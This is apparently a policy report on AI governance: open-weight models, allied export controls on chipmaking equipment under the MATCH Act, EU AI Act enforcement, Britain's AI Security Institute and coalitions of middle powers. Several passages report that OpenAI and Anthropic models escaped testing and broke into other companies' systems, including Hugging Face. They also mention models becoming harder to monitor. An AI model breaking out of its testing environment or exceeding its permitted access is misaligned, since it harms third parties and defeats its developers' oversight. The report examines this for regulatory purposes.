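Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and two cloud companies offered access to the model the same day, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). No government can recall every copy, so an order to withdraw an American model would do little to prevent misuse if an equally capable open-weight model were already available.

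American limits on who may use a model can still be valuable before that happens. If open-weight models are four months behind, a company that releases its best hacking model only to trusted defenders gives them about four months to find and fix weaknesses.

For hacking, the delay may be longer. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Z.ai later claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important cybersecurity test. Although the claim is the company's own, it suggests that the weakness seen in Kimi K3 may not last.

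The foreign developer Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The US government cannot require foreign developers to take such precautions, but it can share test results that give them a reason to.

The US government could also require American cloud companies to check customers who run dangerous open-weight models. That would not stop people who own chips or rent them abroad. Audits and incident reports would keep most of their value, because they also cover models that developers have not released.

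### Can the United States act alone?

Most frontier developers are American, so US law already reaches most of the companies that could create a new danger first. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the break-ins that alarmed Congress in 2026. One view is therefore that waiting for an international agreement would needlessly leave the most serious risks unregulated.

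Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research group GovAI, adds that Americans overestimate several Chinese advantages:

- Talent: of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity: China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
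- Data: only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and no one had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, opponents of a slowdown can use it to object indefinitely. To avoid this, a government could decide in advance how much of its lead to give up. With a seven-month lead, for example, it could allow a three-month slowdown and keep the other four months.

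David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, drew the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3. He warned that the rest of the world "won't play by America's rules" if state regulations and approval requirements slow the country down, according to News Anyway. His argument has some force against a long pause or a slow approval system, but little against incident reports, which hardly slow development.

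The argument for the United States acting alone is stronger for loss of control than for misuse. If the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced model, US rules cover the right companies for as long as the United States leads. But a criminal can use any model that is good enough, including an open-weight one from abroad. US rules can delay such misuse by several months, and the benefit depends largely on how well the country uses that time to prepare its defences.

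## Allied controls on chipmaking equipment

US controls on AI chips work only while China cannot make enough good chips itself, and its ability to make them depends largely on machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The US government can stop American companies from selling equipment to Chinese factories. But if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling, the factories can replace some of what they lose, while the American companies lose customers. The US therefore needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales too, and few US measures short of a treaty depend so heavily on foreign governments.

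### Machines that China cannot replace

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer. How fine a pattern it can print depends on the light's wavelength (λ) and the numerical aperture of its optics (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light they gather. In a single exposure, the theoretical minimum for half the spacing between neighbouring lines is:

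0.25 × λ ÷ NA

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer. This technique, called immersion, raises the numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35, which gives a resolution limit of about 36 nanometres. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light with an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

| Equipment | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes |
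|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | None in commercial use |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML and Nikon | One machine, not confirmed in production |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Some, mostly for less advanced chips |

SMEE, a Chinese company, makes the country's DUV immersion machine, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that China has no domestic equivalent for making chips in volume.

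A factory can get past a DUV machine's limit by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, does this to make Huawei's AI processors. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an industry estimate that only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC would then get half as many working chips from each wafer, so each one would cost at least twice as much, before counting the extra exposures. David Dai, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

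Controls on servicing and parts matter as much as controls on sales because these machines need constant repair, calibration and software updates. A ban on sales stops China from adding machines, but the number that work would gradually fall if servicing were banned too. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so.

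### What the allies agreed to and what they left open

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Japan and the Netherlands widened their controls after the United States restricted its own equipment exports in October 2022. Allies usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its decisions require consensus, so Russia, a member, can block them. The three governments instead reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023.

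In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, without naming China as the target. In September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. Chinese factories therefore had most of a year after the US rules to buy equipment they expected to lose access to. Even after the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, they could still buy many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and get allied engineers to maintain those they already owned.

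China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China bought over $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

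Moolenaar's House China committee found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold Chinese state-owned companies $9.5 billion of lithography and other chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, opposes new legislation but accepts those figures. The totals include American sales, so allied loopholes explain only part of the increase.

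The purchases seem to have helped Huawei. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, writes in Townhall that the company shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If he is right, the DeepSeek transcript's figure of 750,000 for Huawei's 2026 capacity is too low. Some of the processors may have come from stockpiled parts, so shipments don't exactly measure what Chinese factories can produce.

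### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. Its House and Senate sponsors come from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to BillTrack50.

Eastland's unnamed sources say negotiators have agreed to put the act in the final defence bill. Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not published or passed the bill. The Korea Times reports that administration officials have given technical advice on the act without endorsing it.

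The fullest public wording is the version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered the committee in April, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Allies would have to adopt two kinds of control:

- For "key chokepoint" equipment, they would require a licence for sales anywhere in China and normally refuse it. This equipment includes machines that China cannot produce in volume at a quality close to the market leader's, and a list of lithography and other tools.
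- For certain Chinese factories, they would apply the same policy to almost all equipment and parts, and require a licence for servicing. The factories include those making advanced chips, those of SMIC and two memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, and those of Chinese toolmakers.

The second control would stop a Chinese company from buying a machine for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one. Restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers would also make it harder for them to develop replacements.

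The House and Senate versions differ on timing. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate's terms.

| | House committee text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Latest deadline if the president signs on 20 December 2026 | 16 October 2027 | 17 August 2027 |
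| When the US must act | Officials cannot certify that every ally has complied | Diplomacy has failed and more delay would materially harm US security |

The Senate's longer list of conditions gives the president more room to avoid a confrontation. Officials who did not want to act could say that diplomacy still had a chance. The House version would make that harder, because it allows an extension only if an ally is already taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls.

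If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's companies. Under the House version, it could claim authority over any foreign machine with American parts, however few, or with chips designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips. Commerce could also restrict American components. ASML, for example, makes many of its DUV light sources in San Diego.

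The US controls could end once the ally adopted its own. Commerce would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The House version would expire after five years.

Eastland reports that earlier wording of the bill would have blocked companies such as ASML from maintaining restricted machines, while the final wording lets them do so with American permission. The effect depends on how often the Commerce Department grants that permission. If it usually does, Chinese factories could keep most of their existing machines running.

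### How the allies have responded

The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act on 18 November, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers the act's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the act from passing.

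ASML has a lot to lose, though less than it did two years ago. Zhang reports that it expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+ puts the possible loss at up to $9 billion in sales, of which servicing accounts for $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The concession on servicing would therefore protect at most about a sixth of the total:

$1.5 billion ÷ $9 billion ≈ 17%

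That helps explain why the compromise did not satisfy the Dutch. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said on 4 December that his government's position had not changed and that it would consider how to resist the MATCH Act if Congress passed it, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the issue with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

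The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argues that allies should agree on export controls instead of having them imposed. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US* reports that France and Ireland support the Dutch. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, agreed to keep talking but pointed out that the proposal came from Congress.

Japan has at least as much business at risk. Tokyo Electron earns a bigger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, according to the Hindustan Times, and the act would also cover Nikon's immersion machines. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned that if Tokyo tightened its equipment controls further, they might retaliate by cutting off minerals that Japanese carmakers need.

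South Korea's interests are mixed. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need foreign equipment. The House version of the act exempts existing factories whose owners are based outside China, so these could keep operating, but new ones would not qualify. The act would also restrict CXMT and YMTC, the Korean companies' main Chinese competitors, which gives South Korea less reason than the Netherlands to oppose it.

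Allied companies could also face conflicting legal orders. Under decrees that China issued this year, a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, according to IO+. If ASML refused to service a machine because of US law, it might break Chinese law.

### Persuasion or compulsion

One theory is that allied cooperation lasts longer when allies agree with the policy and share its benefits. The other is that allies will not give up valuable sales until US law applies to their companies anyway. There is some support for both in the record.

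In 2019, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Americans also applied heavy pressure, but the decision was up to the Dutch, who let the export licence lapse, and the machine never shipped.

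In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch updated their own rules and took over the licensing in September 2024. Amuse on X treats this as proof that flexible diplomacy works. It is at least as good evidence for compulsion, because the United States imposed its own licence requirement before the Dutch updated their rules.

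US persuasion of allies has been least effective on the servicing of chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers have been out of China's advanced factories since late 2022, but four years of diplomacy have not persuaded the allies to match US restrictions. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a bipartisan bill to restrict China's access to US chip technology as critical to protecting the American and allied lead in chipmaking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

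Compulsion can also fail, as it did in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave up within five months. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to obey renewed US sanctions on Iran, but Total and Maersk left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the American market and financial system. ASML relies on American components and customers, so it would probably obey the United States too. But American chip factories need ASML's equipment, which limits how severely the United States can punish the company.

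A legal deadline makes a threat more believable, but it also reduces what the president can offer. Amuse on X imagines Jetten proposing to stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese factories at once, in return for continued sales to some older factories. That might slow China's AI chip production sooner than a wider ban would. Under the House version, Trump could accept the offer only if the Dutch rules had the same practical effect as American ones. The strongest counterargument is that presidents have had the freedom to accept such deals since 2022 and have not closed the servicing gap.

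A deadline also gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. If they kept spending $9 billion a year with ASML, they would spend almost $6 billion more in 240 days:

$9 billion × 240 ÷ 365 ≈ $5.9 billion

They would probably buy faster than that once they knew a ban was coming. Washington could reduce the problem by asking allies to freeze sales during the talks. The House version requires officials to report after 120 days on what incentives might persuade the allies, but does not fund any. Covering part of the lost sales, or guaranteeing that American companies will face identical limits, would make agreement more likely.

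### Pax Silica

The United States leads a coalition on AI supply chains called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, the most important country for lithography, took part in the first meeting but did not sign there.

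The members say they intend to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology. The declaration does not list machines that members must control, set a deadline or penalise a member that keeps selling to China. The coalition could still be a good place to negotiate benefits in return for controls, since Japan and South Korea want secure supplies of minerals and energy as well as access to the Chinese market.

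### The satellite precedent

In 1998 Congress used that year's defence bill to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Members feared that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Tiahrt voted for the measure and now considers it a mistake. Foreign manufacturers developed suppliers outside the United States and advertised satellites free of controlled American parts. Officials could not change the rules themselves because the requirement was written into law, and Congress took nearly 15 years to reform them.

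Tiahrt's column does not show how much of the American industry's decline the controls caused, and demand for satellites also fell in those years. The foreign companies may also have had more trouble doing without American parts than they claimed. Some of the supposedly unrestricted satellites sold by Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, reportedly contained controlled American components.

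The satellite analogy is weak for lithography. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998 and needed only to replace some parts. China has no commercial substitute for an EUV machine, and ASML would need years to redesign its machines without American components. The House version would probably cover even the redesigned machines because of the chips inside them.

The argument that controls would help Chinese toolmakers is stronger for etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and losing foreign competitors would help them grow faster. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would also speed up Chinese development of competing lithography tools. Moolenaar replies that Beijing plans to push foreign toolmakers out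 of its market anyway, so those companies would eventually lose these sales.

A servicing ban could also help China copy the machines. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that a Chinese company might take over the abandoned scanners, hire ASML's local staff and study the parts and data. A poorly maintained scanner would still produce fewer chips in the meantime.

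China had started developing EUV machines before Congress considered the act. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype, which had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Whether the controls are worth it therefore depends partly on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. In a hypothetical example, China makes 100 units of AI chips a year under the current rules, and 300 once it has its own EUV machines in 2035. Tighter controls cut production to 60 units a year but make China work harder, so it gets the machines in 2033.

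| Total production from 2027 to the end of | Current rules | Tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 600 | 360 |
| 2033 | 700 | 660 |
| 2034 | 800 | 960 |

Tighter controls leave China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have until sometime in 2034, and more afterwards. People who expect the greatest danger before 2030 should favour them, but those who expect it in the late 2030s have reason to worry about the satellite precedent.

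The controls would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs more DUV machines to expand production. The White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the act to equipment for advanced chips. That would reduce the harm to carmakers and might make the act easier for allies to accept. But some of the machines used for 28-nanometre chips can also make advanced chips through repeated exposure, so the allies would need to inspect factories to know which chips the machines were making.

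## Rules and model testing in the EU, the UK and other countries

The Dutch government can influence AI development because China has no substitute for ASML's machines. Most governments control nothing as hard to replace, and few have a leading frontier developer to regulate, but they can still affect how American developers behave. The EU sets conditions that companies must meet to sell models there, Britain has testing expertise that developers and other governments use, and Canada wants countries to bargain jointly.

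Foreign rules matter to Congress because they can partly make up for missing federal ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that no US federal AI law required them to report.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All these companies must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

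The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US bills. Even that would miss DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴, but the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
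- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model by the time they release it, and normally let outside evaluators test it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

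Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had also signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

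### The Commission's powers

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million:

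€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

At OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025, the maximum would be:

$20 billion × 0.03 = $600 million

That is about 11 days of sales. It is also more than six times the $90 million a company would owe under the FRONTIER Act for breaking three rules for 30 days, though the American fine would keep growing. Losing the European market would hurt a large developer much more than either fine.

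The new powers matter because the EU previously relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also held four or five meetings about Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for hacking, without getting access. Since August the Commission has been able to require access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how companies must provide it.

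### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

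The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the summer's break-ins. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

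As of October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That is not surprising so soon after enforcement began. The EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018, and the first large fine under it, €50 million against Google, came eight months later.

A shortage of experts may limit enforcement more than a shortage of legal powers. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, appointed that month, supports them. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, and the Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or request changes. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control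 and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office is also building secure facilities to test models itself, which it needs because much of what it knows comes from the companies. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results.

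*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that enforcement will matter more than the rules' technical details or scope in keeping AI rules useful as the technology changes. The sample was small and included very few people from industry, who might have worried more about what the rules required.

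### Models that escape during testing

Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the incidents that the Commission is investigating, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts testing before release, except under real-world conditions.

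A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this argument. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers escaped models.

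Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on which model is involved. Two models took part in that attack. OpenAI was still testing one internally, while the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was further along. If the escape had involved only an unreleased model, the Commission would have had to rely entirely on its disputed reading of the Act.

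This gap is a good reason for Congress not to leave frontier safety to the EU. A developer could use its most dangerous model internally for months before selling it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois address this more directly by requiring large developers' safety frameworks to cover internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The FRONTIER Act would also require this.

### Do companies apply EU rules worldwide?

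The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. This can happen in two ways, each of which needs its own evidence: companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because it is simpler than running two systems, or other legislatures may copy the rule into their own laws.

A company will apply a rule worldwide if doing so costs less than treating Europe separately. For example, if extending a safety test to the rest of the world costs an extra $5 million and training a separate model for Europe costs $500 million, the company will test one model and sell it everywhere. A label on AI-generated images is different, because a company can switch it on only for European users.

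Companies have applied EU rules outside Europe in some cases but not others. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C port worldwide in 2023, a year before an EU rule required one in Europe. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's privacy law to its customers everywhere in 2018. But Facebook changed its terms that year so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would not come under the same law.

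Frontier safety is closer to the iPhone case, because developers train and test a model once for all their customers. If European regulators made OpenAI fix its test environments, Americans would be safer too. But there is little direct evidence that the EU has changed developers' behaviour worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use company-wide safety frameworks, but they published the first versions in 2023 and 2024, before the EU's code existed, so the EU may have copied the companies more than the other way round.

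Developers can also withhold a model from Europe. That protects Europeans if the model is risky, but it doesn't protect anyone else, and it deprives European companies of the model's benefits.

### Do other legislatures copy them?

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told a Canadian workshop that Peru and Vietnam had adopted AI laws closely mirroring the EU's, according to a report from Ivey Business School. Both countries sort AI uses by risk, as the EU does. But neither has a frontier developer, so although their laws show that the EU's approach is popular, they don't make frontier models much safer.

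South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for very large models and rules for "high-impact" uses, which resemble the EU's high-risk category. Japan's 2025 law is much lighter. It promotes AI research and use, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give guidance.

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
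| Compute threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Main duty for the largest models | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Assess and reduce risks, report results to the science ministry | Cooperate with government policy |
| Highest fine for breaking it | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was taking in enough revenue to cover the Korean fine in about half a minute, and the Korean government has promised at least a year without fines. The law could still be useful if companies want good relations with Korean officials, or if the required reports contain information that other governments don't have.

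Among US state laws, Colorado's original AI Act most closely resembled the EU's high-risk rules, which cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. But Colorado weakened its law before enforcing it, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Other legislatures therefore have little enforcement experience to learn from in either place.

The duties in the three state frontier laws also resemble those in the EU's code, but this is weak evidence that the states copied it. Both more likely drew on the promises to publish safety frameworks that developers made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the code appeared. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 executive order, not the EU's.

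Similar rules in different jurisdictions can reduce duplicate compliance work, even if no government copied another. A company that met the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would also meet the EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Congress could reduce duplication further by accepting a report written for the EU when it contains the information federal law requires.

### American pressure on foreign rules

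The Trump administration has opposed foreign AI rules since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris that February against regulating AI excessively, and the US mission to the EU lobbied against the draft code of practice in April. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

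It is hard to tell how much American pressure has achieved. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and Ojanen and colleagues link the Commission's proposals to loosen digital regulation to growing geopolitical competition. But large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a delay. The duties for frontier models, which matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, took effect on schedule. Despite American threats, the Commission also fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital platforms, according to etailment.

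The Democrats' election victory has encouraged European officials. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU is renewing its push for global AI rules, hoping Trump's weaker position will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen thinks working with Congress offers a chance to discuss AI governance but will take time. Trump will still run trade policy until January 2029, so European governments cannot assume a friendlier Congress would protect them from retaliation.

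### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government has influence over frontier AI mainly because it hired good researchers early. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's.

Under voluntary agreements, developers let the institute test some models before release. In May 2026, it was the only government body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder. It had reported in April that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders.

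These tests can lead to safer products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of those weaknesses led OpenAI to change its systems. Developers get free testing from experts who can consult the intelligence services, which helps explain why they cooperate even though no law requires it.

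The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. A developer can submit its models late, limit what testers see or stop cooperating. Testers may also hesitate to criticise a company in public if they need its permission to see its next model. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by September 2026. The institute does not depend on developers for access to open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which it tested in July, because anyone can download them.

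| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | About 40 (June 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
| Right to demand access | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| Power to fine or withdraw a model | Yes | No |
| Direct testing of Mythos by May 2026 | No | Yes |

An AI Office with a legal right to access but too few testers might not know what to look for. Expert testers without legal power seem to have achieved more so far, but they would be in a weaker position if a large developer decided to hide something. The office that the FRONTIER Act would create needs both expertise and legal power.

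### The network of institutes

Ten governments agreed in 2024 to set up an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measuring and evaluating advanced AI, with Britain as coordinator.

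The members run joint exercises to find out why different testers get different results from the same model. They have tested models in several languages and, more recently, agents that use software tools. This work is necessary because if a Japanese test and a British test produce different results, a developer can quote the more flattering one, and regulators cannot rely on each other's results.

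The network cannot require any company to hand over a model, and members do not have to act on what they find. It is still valuable to the United States because CAISI cannot hire every good evaluator or test models in every language. Foreign institutes would also preserve some expertise if a future administration cut CAISI's staff.

### Bargaining together

Canada has a well-regarded AI research community but little power over American developers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a participant at a Canadian event who said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Speakers there thought middle powers could have more influence over AI companies by acting together.

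Carney proposed a "technology stability board" in September 2026, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release. On 22 September, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 15 other countries called on UN members to explore a similar institution. This institution would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds. Karadeglija reports that Trump spoke against global control of AI the same day.

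The model for an AI board is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. It monitors the financial system and recommends rules, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. Its recommendations have influence because its members include the United States, China and other countries with large banks, whose regulators can put the recommendations into practice. If the United States did not join an AI board, no member could regulate most frontier developers in their home country.

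The board also does not exist yet. When reporters asked Solomon on 3 December whether it would be set up, he said that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

A coalition could also build its own technology. Canada's national AI strategy, published in June 2026, proposes that like-minded democracies pool resources, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Canada and Germany have promised up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI. Companies' yearly capital spending on AI is about 3,000 times that amount. LawZero might find a safer design that larger developers adopt, but it is unlikely to compete with them on scale.

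### What a coalition could withhold

To demand more than companies would accept voluntarily, a coalition needs something to withhold:

- Customers: members could bar models that fail a shared test, or at least stop buying them for government.
- Sites and electricity: Canada and Norway could refuse permits or cheap hydropower to data centres whose customers break the rules.
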